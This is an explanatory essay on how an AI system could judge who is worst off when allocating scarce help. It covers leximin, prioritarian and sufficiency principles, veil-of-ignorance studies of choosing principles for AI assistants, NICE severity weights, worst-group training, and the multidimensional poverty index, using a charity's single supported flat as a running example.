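# How an AI system could judge who is worst off

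## What it means to single out the worst off

Under many moral principles, help should go first to the worst off. Philosophers disagree about how strong that priority should be. Hospitals, charities and public agencies already act on rough versions of it whenever they have less to give than people need. An AI system that follows such a principle, or helps someone else follow it, needs a way to tell who is worst off, and the principles give little guidance on that.

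Suppose a charity runs supported flats and has one left. Three households have applied, and a caseworker asks an AI assistant to help choose among them. A man with a serious chronic illness lives alone in his car. A mother and two children sleep in a relative's living room. A couple still have a home but will lose it next month, and probably their jobs with it. The man looks worst off, but the flat comes without nursing care, so it would help him only a little. The mother and children would gain a lot, and the couple would gain slightly more.

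Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Street-Level AI* that homeless services currently put the most vulnerable household first, while medical triage often prioritises whoever will improve most. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 458 online participants compared pairs of homeless households and gave one of each pair the scarcer, more intensive kind of housing. Some participants favoured the household more likely to become homeless again, and others favoured the one less likely to. Caseworkers can face conflicting pressures, because policy often directs them to serve the most vulnerable, while their employers judge them on outcomes that favour whoever will benefit most (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Rank?*).

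From here on, the "worst off" means the person or group with the lowest level of whatever is being compared, over a stated period and within a stated population. The man in the car may be the worst off among three applicants but not in the city. The *currency* is what we compare people by, such as income or well-being, and changing it can change which household is worst off.

### Principles that put the worst off first

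We can see where the principles differ by treating each household as a single unit and giving it an invented number for well-being. The man is at 4, the mother and children at 9, and the couple at 16. Getting the flat would raise them to 5, 16 and 24 respectively.

| Who gets the flat | Man | Mother and children | Couple | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 5 | 9 | 16 | 30 | 9.24 |
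| The mother and children | 4 | 16 | 16 | 36 | 10.00 |
| The couple | 4 | 9 | 24 | 37 | 9.90 |

Utilitarianism, which is usually contrasted with all these views, adds up well-being regardless of who has it. It ranks the couple first, then the mother and children, then the man.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines *leximin* as the rule that one outcome is better than another if its worst-off person is better off. If those two people are equally well off, the rule compares the second-worst-off, and so on. The man comes first under leximin because housing him leaves nobody below 5, while either alternative leaves someone at 4. The mother and children come next because housing them raises the second-lowest level to 16, while housing the couple leaves it at 9.

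Leximin is close to the *difference principle* of the political philosopher John Rawls, under which social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. But Rawls intended his principle for institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he identified the least advantaged with the lowest income class (a definition that has its own problems) and applied the principle when legislators design an economy, whose rules then settle particular cases. Strictly, then, the difference principle doesn't apply to the flat. It is also unclear whether it applies to a company's AI product, since, as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains, philosophers dispute whether private corporations belong to the "basic structure" that Rawls's principles govern.

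*Prioritarianism* keeps the utilitarian's sum but counts a gain for more when it goes to someone lower down. Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture made the view prominent, put it this way: "Benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are." Formally, one passes each person's well-being *w* through a function *g* that always rises but flattens as it goes, and then adds up the results:

$$g(w_1) + g(w_2) + \ldots + g(w_N)$$

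With the square root as *g*, the mother and children come first, the couple second and the man a distant third. But with *g(w)* = −1/*w*, which curves much more sharply, the man wins narrowly, with a gain of 0.050 against 0.049 for the mother and children. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, see this freedom to choose *g* as an attraction of prioritarianism, because a prioritarian can settle anywhere between utilitarianism, which gives the worse off no extra priority, and leximin, which gives them absolute priority. It also means that somebody has to choose the curve, and in this example that choice determines who gets the flat.

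*Sufficiency* views give priority only to people who do not yet have enough. Crisp (2003) argued for this with an example called "Beverly Hills", in which one can give fine wine either to ten rich people, raising each from 80 to 82, or to ten thousand super-rich people, raising each from 90 to 92. The rich are worse off than the super-rich, but Crisp thinks that priority for the worse off ends well below that level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a version in which gains below the threshold come first, weighted as a prioritarian would weight them, and the unweighted sum of gains above it breaks ties. With a threshold of 8, only the man falls short, so he comes first, then the couple, then the mother and children, which is a fourth ordering of the same three households. If the threshold is 12 instead, the flat goes to the mother and children.

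For someone building a system, the more practical difference is the information each rule requires. Utilitarianism requires only the size of each gain. Leximin requires only the order of people's levels under each option, but it is very sensitive to that order. If the man's gain shrinks from 1 to a hundredth, leximin still houses him, but if it shrinks to zero, he drops to last. No caseworker can measure well-being that precisely. Prioritarianism is less sensitive but requires more information, since levels and gains must be measured on one common scale.

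Absolute priority also has side effects on groups. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms (2026)* gives a housing example in which families rank ahead of single adults. Under a strict ranking, refugees would have a 26% higher chance of getting housing than non-refugees. A weighted rule that spread places across categories cut the gap to 13%.

### What people choose for an AI assistant

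Rawls proposed choosing among principles as if from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society you will occupy. He predicted that people would then favour the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the total. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested these predictions in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, with people choosing a principle for an AI assistant.

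The five online studies recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom, and the analysis covered the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees for a bonus in a group of four. The other three members were bots, though most of the studies presented them as people. The members' fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could add to some members' harvests. The participant chose the assistant's principle, which was either to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping on the dense fields, or to collect trees for the players "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". A control group knew their own field before choosing, while the others chose behind the veil of ignorance, without knowing theirs.

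In the small opening study, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged by 9.3, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. The two large follow-ups, with about 890 recruits each, gave more reliable estimates, with odds ratios of 2.6 and, in a version that people played in real time, 2.2. In a fourth study, participants were told that their companions were bots, and the veil still had an effect (4.5, again with a wide interval). The fifth replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only bar charts of the results, and found no significant effect. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a post for DeepMind, where the team worked, say that the pattern emerged in all five variations, but the paper's results do not support that. The veil seems to affect people's choices only when they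 see the words "most disadvantaged".

The choices were also fairly stable. After the round, Weidinger and colleagues gave everyone a new random field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the larger descriptive study, some people had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by it. Of these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximise and now stood to lose by it, only about 30% kept their choice in either condition. In the opening study, mentions of fairness explained 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil and attitudes to risk explained 6.5%, which suggests that people were not mainly being cautious about their own prospects.

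The experiments cannot show that people want *absolute* priority for the worst off, because participants could choose between only two principles. An older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered four, and asked 34 groups of five students to agree on one. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) report in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* that 23 groups chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum. One group chose to maximise the income of the worst off. Rawls conceded that mixed principles, which combine a guaranteed minimum with maximising the average, are much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism.

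Deck and colleagues then ran the same exercise with groups of AI agents, and 29 of 33 groups settled on the average with a floor. But the results varied with the model and the language of the agents' personas. With Chinese language models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the floor alone, while 4 did with American ones. When the personas were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree. A developer who lets a language model choose the principle therefore partly determines that choice by picking the model.

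Nobody in the harvesting game had to work out who was worst off, because the density of each field determined it before the round began and the assistant knew the density. Gabriel and McKee acknowledge that the effects of the principles were unusually clear. Even so, in the real-time version, a clumsy player on a dense field could finish with the smallest harvest and get no help, because help depended on field density, not harvest size. Weidinger and colleagues dropped 421 participants from the analysis of whether choices held up, in a study that otherwise analysed 707, because so many harvests differed from what the fields predicted. If starting position and result can differ within sixty seconds of a game with one resource and four players, they can certainly differ in an application for housing.

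### Three settings

How hard it is to find the worst off depends a good deal on what the system is doing.

In the charity's case, the system **ranks people from files**. It has a fixed list of candidates and, ideally, the same facts about each. Many North American communities have ranked people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which turns answers about housing history, health and social support into a score. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services (2025)*, people in Los Angeles who scored between 8 and 17 entered an ordered queue for permanent supportive housing, until researchers and the community found that white clients tended to score higher and that the scores did not capture people's true vulnerability. Language models that rank such files have other problems, including producing different rankings on different runs.

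**Answering one person in conversation** differs from ranking a list of applicants because the assistant has no one to compare the person with. If someone pastes in an eviction letter and asks what it means, the assistant has only what they typed to go on. It has to judge how much the person needs and let that shape the answer, and it can easily guess at circumstances the person never mentioned.

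**Setting a rule or training objective for everyone** means asking which groups will do badly under it, without judging individuals. An agency faces this question when it writes a formula, as does a developer deciding what a model's training will reward. The participants behind the veil and Rawls's legislators were in the same position. A mistake in the rule or objective is repeated in every case but is hard to see from any single one.

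Two kinds of error recur across these settings. *Exclusion error* is the share of people in need whom a method misses. If 50 households are in need and the method finds 30 of them, the exclusion error is 40%. *Inclusion error* is the share of people selected who are not in need. If the method selected 40 households to find those 30, the inclusion error is 25%. Both measures depend on a cutoff for who counts as in need, and they don't account for scarcity. A charity with one flat for three households will turn two away however well it ranks them.

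### Whether a machine should rank people by misfortune

A more basic worry is that nobody should single out the worst off, least of all a machine. *What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson, 1999) gives the classic statement of this worry, aimed at theories that would have the state compensate people for undeserved bad luck. Under such theories, citizens have a claim to help because they are inferior to others in talents, personal qualities or the worth of their lives. Anderson argues that this expresses "contemptuous pity" for the intended recipients, and that deciding who is responsible for their own troubles requires demeaning and intrusive judgements. Anderson imagines the letters that a State Equality Board would send with its payments. The letter to disabled people, as reproduced in TheCollector's *Elizabeth Anderson*, tells them that their lives are "less worth living than the lives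 of normal people".

Jonathan Wolff also argued that a scheme that makes people disclose their lack of talent to get help damages their self-respect, because it makes them reveal something shameful. *What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?* replies that nobody would have reason to feel ashamed in an ideal egalitarian society, which may be right, but applicants for supported housing do not live in such a society.

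Software arguably makes all this worse. The man in the car would learn that a program had compared three lives and judged his the worst, perhaps based on things he never told it. Anderson's alternative avoids the comparison by guaranteeing every law-abiding citizen the social conditions of freedom, which people claim as equals. Where there is enough for everyone, this seems plainly better than a ranking.

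The charity has only one flat, however, so someone is still chosen if it declines to rank the applicants. If it serves them in order of arrival, the flat goes to whoever heard about it first and had the time and paperwork to apply, which is unlikely to be a man living in his car. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a system built with Allegheny County in Pennsylvania that instead uses predictions to reach out proactively with rental assistance. Training objectives can also favour the better off by default. In the harvesting game, an assistant told only to collect as many trees as possible spent its effort on the players who already had the most trees. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel say the observation behind their study was that AI systems without purposeful direction will probably favour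 people who are already well off.

This reply shows that ignoring disadvantage is also a way of distributing help. It does not show that any particular ranking is better than the queue or a lottery, and a bad enough measure will be worse than both. Much of Anderson's complaint also still applies, as a constraint on how a system judges who is worst off. The charity can ask the man where he sleeps and what care he needs, because its choice depends on those facts, but it doesn't need to ask whose fault his situation is or send him a score.

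## Choosing what to compare and over what period

Suppose the man in the car receives disability benefits that give him the highest income per person of the three households waiting for the charity's flat. A system that compares incomes would put him last, while one that compares health would put him first. Before measuring anything, somebody has to choose what to compare, over what period, and below what line a person counts as badly off.

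### The currency

Rawls compared people by *primary goods*, the things anyone would want whatever their plans: basic rights and liberties, free choice of occupation, access to positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. These have advantages for a designer. A caseworker can check someone's income against a bank statement but has no such check for contentment, and nobody has to decide whether a life of prayer is going better than a career in banking. Primary goods also leave people responsible for their own tastes, so someone who is miserable without good wine gets no extra claim to public money.

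In a 1979 lecture called *Equality of What?*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to comparing people by their primary goods, because goods matter for what people can do with them. Suppose two people have the same income, but one of them can't walk. She has to pay for a wheelchair and taxis, so she has less left over, and she still can't get into many buildings. A comparison of primary goods would count the two as equals. Davies writes in *Ageing and terminal illness* that, on Sen's view, more resources cannot cure some people's inability to "convert resources into genuine value".

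The obvious alternative is to compare *well-being*, or how well someone's life is going for them. The strongest argument for this is that goods are only a means to well-being, which also covers pain, grief and loneliness, none of which appear on a list of resources. But people adapt. Someone who has been poor for decades may have learned to want little and so report being fairly satisfied. If well-being means what people report, a system that ranks applicants by it will pass over a man who has got used to living in his car in favour of someone whose misfortune is more recent and who can describe it better.

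Sen proposed comparing *capabilities*, which are a person's real opportunities to do or be things they have reason to value. He called what a person actually does or is a *functioning*. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving share the functioning of being undernourished, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Comparing capabilities handles the wheelchair case, because the woman has fewer opportunities however large her income, and the adaptation case, because a person resigned to living in a car still lacks a home. Capabilities are harder to observe than income, so researchers have built questionnaires to measure them. A designer who counts several capabilities must still decide how to combine them.

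Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, in their 2007 book *Disadvantage*, amended this to "genuine opportunity for secure functioning". The word "secure" accounts for risk. The couple who will lose their home next month would count as housed if we looked only at their functionings today. On Wolff and de-Shalit's view they are already disadvantaged, partly because they may lose the home and partly because people who expect to lose something can't plan around it. Risks that people freely take on, as a mountaineer does, don't count in the same way. The word "genuine" excludes opportunities that a person could take only by sacrificing too much elsewhere. If the mother could afford rent only by working night shifts and leaving the children alone, she doesn't have a genuine opportunity to rent.

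Comparing people on this measure requires prediction. To judge how secure a family's housing is, for example, an AI system would have to predict what a landlord or relative will do next, which is harder than recording where the family slept last night.

No single measure of how well off people are is best in every case, and it seems sensible to choose one based on what is being handed out. For a charity giving small cash grants, income adjusted for the extra costs of disability is probably good enough. A supported flat mainly gives people security, so a charity offering one should compare how secure people's housing is.

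### Now, a whole life, or the future

According to *The difference principle and time* (2008), Rawls's difference principle makes no explicit reference to time, so it doesn't distinguish between flows of income to the least advantaged that add up to the same total. Two people could accept the principle and still disagree about whether a given society satisfies it.

Suppose the man in the car is 60 and had a good salary until two years ago, while the mother is 24 and grew up in care. He is worse off tonight, but she has probably been worse off over their lives so far.

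The case for looking only at the present is that help often meets a need at a particular time. Davies gives the example of pain relief, which we offer without asking how it would contribute to a lifetime free from pain. Davies also borrows a case from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, in which old people on a city block live in crowded, badly run retirement homes while affluent younger people live in pleasant apartments. The old once lived in the apartments and the young will end up in the homes, so everyone's lifetime total is the same. Most people will still think this arrangement is wrong, but a system that compared only lifetime totals would find no difference between the two groups.

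But a snapshot can mislead, because it ranks a medical student with an overdraft as worse off than a shop worker who will earn the same modest wage for forty years. The whole-life view avoids this. It rests on the attractive idea that fairness concerns how people compare, rather than how moments in their lives compare. If one patient is dying at 20 and another at 80, the whole-life view counts the younger as worse off because they have had 60 fewer years of life.

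The philosopher Hugh Lazenby, whose argument Davies examines, concluded that people with short life expectancies belong to the worst-off group. Rawls's difference principle concerns social and economic goods rather than pain, so these people are worst off because they have less time to acquire such goods and less opportunity within that time. The principle would then permit inequalities over whole lives only if they benefited people who will die young.

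Davies grants that, by lifetime primary goods, some young people with terminal illnesses are unavoidably among the worst off, and argues that this is a problem for Rawls's principle. Rawls assumed that society could always improve the position of the worst off or compensate them. It can do neither for some dying people, because money won't extend their lives and there is a limit to what anyone can enjoy in a few bedridden weeks. If no inequality can benefit them, much of what everyone else spends on longer and better lives violates the principle. Leaving them out of the comparison on the ground that they can no longer pursue a plan of life doesn't solve the problem, because it recurs with the next group, people whom treatment could keep alive for a month instead of a week.

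Leximin works slightly better, since it lets resources go to others when nothing can help the worst-off patient, but it would still require buying an expensive drug if the drug gave that patient one extra day.

Even without settling this dispute, a designer should have the system record whether someone is worst off separately from whether they can be helped. Otherwise, the designer may be tempted to understate how badly off someone is because they can't be helped, for example by having the system record that a dying 20-year-old is not so badly off.

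The third option is to compare people's expected futures. The strongest argument for this is that nobody can change the past, so anyone deciding whom to help should compare what lies ahead. England's health service makes this comparison numerically.

### Severity weights for a young and an old patient

NICE, the body that decides which new treatments the health service in England must fund, measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year at half quality counts as 0.5. Normally every QALY has equal weight, but NICE gives extra weight to those gained by patients with severe conditions. It measures severity in two ways. *Absolute shortfall* is the number of future QALYs that patients lose, under current care, compared with the general population of the same age and sex. *Proportional shortfall* is that loss divided by what the general population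 can expect:

$$AS = Q_h - Q_c \qquad\qquad PS = \frac{Q_h - Q_c}{Q_h}$$

Here *Q<sub>h</sub>* is the general population's expected future QALYs and *Q<sub>c</sub>* is the patients'. An absolute shortfall of at least 12 QALYs or a proportional shortfall of at least 0.85 gets a weight of 1.2. The weight rises to 1.7 at 18 QALYs or 0.95. If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. Future years count for less, at a discount rate of 3.5% a year.

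*Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024) provides a worked example for the older patient, with an average age of 62. For the younger one, we can adapt Wailoo's simplified illustration of a 20-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 in full health. Suppose the illness halves this patient's quality of life and causes death at 50.

| | Aged 20 | Aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected QALYs without the condition | 25.82 | 12.69 |
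| Expected QALYs with it, under current care | 9.52 | 6.03 |
| Absolute shortfall | 16.30 | 6.66 |
| Proportional shortfall | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Weight | 1.2 | 1 |

The older patient has less good life left but gets the lower weight. Neither patient's proportional shortfall comes near 0.85, so the weights depend on the absolute shortfall, which is larger for the young patient mainly because a young person has more to lose. Few people stay in full health until 80, as these figures assume, but the young patient's weight would be 1.2 for any expected total between 21.5 and 27.5 QALYs. On these figures, a 20-year-old reaches the 1.2 weight with as many as 13.8 QALYs still to come, while a 62-year-old has to be down to 1.9.

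NICE set its standard threshold at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY from April 2026. A weight of 1.2 raises the top of that range to £42,000, and a weight of 1.7 raises it to £59,500. NICE applies the weight to a treatment for a whole patient group, using the group's average age, and does not score individuals.

Absolute shortfall tends to favour people who have had fewer years, but it isn't a lifetime view because, as Wailoo points out, it ignores past health. A 62-year-old who has been ill since birth gets the same weight as one who was healthy until recently, if their prospects are the same. Proportional shortfall tends to give older people more weight than absolute shortfall does. *Severity and death* shows that it treats a 40-year-old's death at 50 and a 70-year-old's death at 72 and a half as equally severe, because each loses three quarters of the years up to 80. NICE uses whichever measure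 gives the higher weight, so it has not chosen between these two ideas of what it is to be badly off.

The benchmark also depends on whom patients are compared with. NICE compares them with everyone of the same age and sex, regardless of income. Wailoo warns that this overstates severity for conditions that mostly affect poorer people, who would tend to die earlier even without the condition. That is correct if severity means how much the disease takes away. But if the aim is to identify who is worst off, correcting for this would be perverse, because poor patients would get less priority for having had less to lose.

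NICE chose its cut-offs largely for budgetary reasons. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues explain in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that NICE replaced an older rule favouring patients near the end of life and chose cut-offs and weights that would keep the average weight per decision about the same. The average was 1.116 when they applied the new weights to 464 earlier decisions, and 1.125 in the first 91 decisions made under them. But cut-offs chosen to keep spending level can be far from the point at which people think severity begins. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* reports that members of the public give priority at a substantially lower level of severity than NICE does.

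Changing how quality of life is measured can have little effect on how severity is weighted. NICE adopted a new way of scoring quality of life in August 2026. In *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026) applied the new scores to 39 earlier decisions and found that the severity weight changed in one.

### Where to draw the line

Rawls intended his principle to serve a group, not only the single worst-off person, and he allowed gains and losses to be traded off between its members. He admitted that defining the group was a "serious difficulty", and his suggestions included everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) found in *Who are the least advantaged?* that such definitions leave surprisingly little room for trade-offs.

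The argument starts from a weak form of the principle. One outcome is more just than another if everyone who falls below the line in either outcome does at least as well in the first, and at least one of them does better. This holds whatever happens to people who are above the line in both.

In the outcomes (1, 2, 12) and (1, 3, 5), each number is one person's level of benefit and the line is the average, which is 5 in the first outcome and 3 in the second. The first two people fall below the line in the first outcome, and only the first person does in the second. Neither of them loses by moving to (1, 3, 5) and the second person gains, so (1, 3, 5) must be more just. A natural way to allow trade-offs, adding up everyone's benefits and ignoring whatever lies above the line, ranks the outcomes the wrong way round, because the first scores 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 and the second scores 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.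 The richest person's extra benefit in the first outcome raises the average, so more of that person's benefit counts.

Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that this defect affects more than one formula. Their proof uses a chain of comparisons, which we can follow with invented numbers, again with the average as the line.

| Outcome | Average | Who is below it |
|---|---|---|
| A: (5, 5, 30) | 13.3 | First and second person |
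| B: (3, 4, 4) | 3.7 | First person |
| C: (2, 40, 40) | 27.3 | First person |
| D: (1, 12, 30) | 14.3 | First and second person |

D can't be more just than A, although someone who cares about the bottom group as a whole might well prefer D, since the second person gains 7 and the first loses only 4. A is more just than B because both members of the group have more. B is more just than C because the first person is the only one below the line in either and has 3 instead of 2. C is more just than D, again because both members have more. If D were also more just than A, the ranking would be circular.

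The odd step is from C to B, which takes 36 units from each of two people to give one person a single unit. It counts as an improvement because the average leaves the second and third people out of the group in B, although they are barely better off than the first. The same happens with any line set at some percentage of the average or the median, up to 100%, whenever the worst-off person falls below it in both outcomes. Under all these definitions, an outcome can never be more just than another if its worst-off person is worse off, which makes them close to leximin.

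The definition that avoids this result sets the line a fixed distance above the *lowest* level. With a distance of 5, everyone in B belongs to the group, so the comparison with C is no longer automatic, the chain of comparisons fails, and trade-offs become possible. Tungodden and Vallentyne give the example of (1, 5, 10) against (2, 2, 10). The lines are at 6 and 7, and the benefits up to the line total 12 and 11, so the first outcome ranks higher even though its worst-off person has less. An absolute line, such as the minimum for a decent life, also avoids the result.

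Rankings can become circular again if one uses the same line for both outcomes in a comparison, sets it a fixed distance above the lower of the two minimums, and adds up benefits as before, even though sharing a line seems natural. Tungodden and Vallentyne could neither find a version that avoids this nor prove that none exists. They also reject the common practice of defining the worst off as the bottom fifth, because in (1, 1, 2, 3, 4) it includes only one of the two people who are equally badly off.

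These results apply only to a designer who gives the group absolute priority. They don't affect an agency that uses 60% of median income to decide who may apply and then, as a prioritarian would, gives more weight to gains for worse-off applicants. For the charity, an absolute line or a band just above the worst case looks better than any percentage-based threshold. The band also keeps small measurement errors at the very bottom from determining who gets priority.

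### When the worst off are those the model serves worst

Machine-learning researchers have a definition of their own, which needs no theory of disadvantage. Training normally minimises a model's average *loss*, a number that grows with the size of its mistakes. If a model errs on 5% of cases in a group of 900 people and on 30% in a group of 100, its average error is 7.5%. A second model with errors of 9% and 12% averages 9.3%, so ordinary training prefers the first. Worst-group training prefers the second, because it picks the model settings *θ* that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

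$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

The inner part is the average loss *ℓ* over examples from group *g*. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa and colleagues trained image and language models this way. They gained little at first because large networks can fit their training examples almost perfectly, so no group had a high training loss left to reduce. When they kept the networks from fitting so closely, accuracy for the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points over ordinary training.

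That method requires a group label for every training example, and developers often lack such labels or may not collect them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that protects any group above a chosen minimum size without information about who belongs to it. In effect, the method ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the rest more steeply the further they exceed it. It was meant to prevent a spiral in which badly served users leave, the data contain fewer people like them, and the next model serves them worse. But an example can also have a high loss because somebody typed in the wrong answer, and the method then gives that error extra weight in training.

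Both papers draw on the idea of protecting whoever does worst. This is a sensible goal for a speech recogniser or a translation tool, where the quality of the service is what is being distributed, but it does not identify who is worst off in any wider sense. Suppose the charity trains a model to predict who will still be homeless in a year. The model correctly predicts that the man in the car will be, so its loss for him is close to zero. Its loss is high for a freelance designer whose large but erratic income makes her case harder to predict, so worst-group training will focus on people like her. Even perfect predictions for both of them would leave him living in the car. The model also has no loss at all for someone who never appears in the data, perhaps because they have no phone or never applied.

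A low worst-group error shows that a system works about equally well for the groups its developer thought to check. That is worth having, but it does not measure who needs the flat.

### A specification for the charity

The charity should write down all these choices before anyone opens a file. They fit on half a page. Here is one reasonable version.

| Choice | The charity's answer |
|---|---|
| Currency | Secure functioning in one respect, which is having somewhere safe to sleep. Health is left to another service, because the flat comes without nursing care. |
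| Period | The next three months. Past hardship does not count. |
| Population | Households with an application for this flat on the closing date. |
| Cut-off | An absolute line: no safe indoor place to sleep that the household can count on for the whole period. |
| Who decided | The trustees, after meeting caseworkers and former residents. |

The man is below the line. The couple would count as housed in a snapshot, but they are also below the line unless they have somewhere to go next month. The mother and children could be on either side, depending on how long the relative will let them stay. The caseworker has to ask, because that information isn't in the file.

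## Counting overlapping deprivations in a household

The charity could compare its three applicants on safe housing alone, because a flat is all it has to give. A government that can provide food, school places and water pipes can't compare families on just one thing. If one family is hungry, another has children out of school and a third has both problems, the government needs a way to combine these facts into a judgement about who is worst off.

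Separate statistics on hunger and schooling don't show who has several problems at once. Suppose a village has four residents. One is hungry, one never went to school, one has no clean water and one has no electricity. In the next village, one resident has all four problems and the other three have none. Each problem affects a quarter of the people in each village, so the rates are identical. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster use a pair of cases like this in *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011) to explain their approach, which defines being poor as having several deprivations at the same time. If we require at least two, nobody in the first village is poor and one person in the second is.

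### From indicators to a score

Alkire and Foster (2008), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed a method with two kinds of cut-off, one for each indicator and one for the household as a whole. It identifies who is poor in six steps:

1. Choose the indicators. The data on all of them must concern the same household.
2. Draw a line for each indicator to mark what is enough, such as six years of schooling.
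3. Compare the household with each line, and record 1 where it falls short and 0 where it doesn't.
4. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Add up the weights of the indicators on which the household falls short. The total is its deprivation score.
6. Choose a second cut-off, *k*. Every household with a score of at least *k* is poor.

In symbols, the score of household *i* is

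$$c_i = \sum_j w_j\, g_{ij}$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of indicator *j*, and *g<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the household falls short on it and 0 otherwise.

The second cut-off, *k*, is unusual. Most earlier methods counted people as poor if they fell short on any dimension, and the opposite extreme is to require that they fall short on every one. Neither rule separates people very well. Alkire and Foster cite a study of India with ten dimensions, in which 97% of the population was poor under the first rule and 0.1% under the second. Setting *k* between these extremes can pick out a group of a size that an agency could help, but somebody has to choose *k* and defend the choice.

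To describe a whole population, the method then sets the score of everyone who isn't poor to zero. The *headcount*, *H*, is the share of people who are poor. The *intensity*, *A*, is the average deprivation score among poor people only. Their product is the *adjusted headcount ratio*, *M*<sub>0</sub>, which is also the average score across the population once the zeros are in place:

$$M_0 = H \times A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\ c_i \ge k} c_i$$

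The intensity matters because a headcount doesn't change when a poor family gets electricity but remains poor. *M*<sub>0</sub> does fall in that case.

The method records only whether a household falls short on each indicator, so it can use facts that have no natural units, such as what a floor is made of. It also stops a strength in one area from cancelling a shortfall in another, so a large income doesn't make up for an undernourished child. But it ignores how far short people fall. *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, gives an example in which the income line is 500, and people with 300 and 400 count as equally deprived of income. A second measure, *M*<sub>1</sub>, corrects this by multiplying *M*<sub>0</sub> by the average gap, where each gap is measured as a fraction of the line. The income gap is 0.4 for the first person and 0.2 for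 the second. *M*<sub>1</sub> requires every indicator to have proper units, and most of the facts in a household survey don't.

### The global index

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and an Oxford research centre directed by Alkire launched the best-known application, the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI). It has ten indicators in three dimensions. Each dimension carries a third of the weight, split equally among its indicators.

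| Dimension | Indicator | A household falls short if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | any child, or any adult under 70, is undernourished, among those with data | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | a child under 18 in the family died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | nobody old enough to have finished six years of school has done so | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | a child young enough to be in the first eight classes is out of school | 1/6 |
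| Living standards | Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Sanitation | its toilet is below the UN standard or shared with other households | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Drinking water | it has no safe source, or the round trip on foot takes 30 minutes or more | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Housing | it has a floor of earth or another natural material, or its walls or roof are natural or makeshift | 1/18 |
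| Living standards | Assets | it has no car or truck, and at most one of a radio, TV, phone, computer, animal cart, bicycle, motorbike and fridge | 1/18 |

Everyone in a household gets the household's score, and the cut-off is one third. A household can reach it by being deprived in any two of the health and education indicators, in one of those and three living-standard indicators, or in all six living-standard indicators.

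### Four households

Suppose there are four households of equal size. In household A, somebody is undernourished and nobody has finished six years of school. Household B cooks on wood, shares a latrine, fetches water from an hour away, has no electricity and lives on a dirt floor, but it owns a phone and a bicycle. Household C has both of A's problems and also lacks adequate cooking fuel, sanitation and housing. Household D has no deprivations.

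| Household | Number of deprivations | Deprivation score | Poor? | Score that enters *M*<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2/6 = 0.333 | Yes | 0.333 |
| B | 5 | 5/18 = 0.278 | No | 0 |
| C | 5 | 2/6 + 3/18 = 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |

Half of the people are poor, so *H* is 0.5. The intensity *A* is the average of 0.333 and 0.5, or 0.417, and *M*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5 × 0.417 = 0.208.

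Household B has as many deprivations as C and more than A, but the index doesn't count it as poor, so its five deprivations don't affect *M*<sub>0</sub>. According to Vajiram and Ravi's study guide *Multidimensional Poverty Index*, people with scores from one fifth to just below one third, like B, are "vulnerable", while those with scores of one half or more, like C, are in "severe" poverty. B would count as poor if living standards carried 40% of the weight instead of a third.

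B would also count as poor if its phone broke, because it would then own only one of the listed assets and its score would reach one third. *M*<sub>0</sub> would rise from 0.208 to 0.292, because all six of B's deprivations would enter the average at once. If C lost an item of the same weight, *M*<sub>0</sub> would rise by only 0.014.

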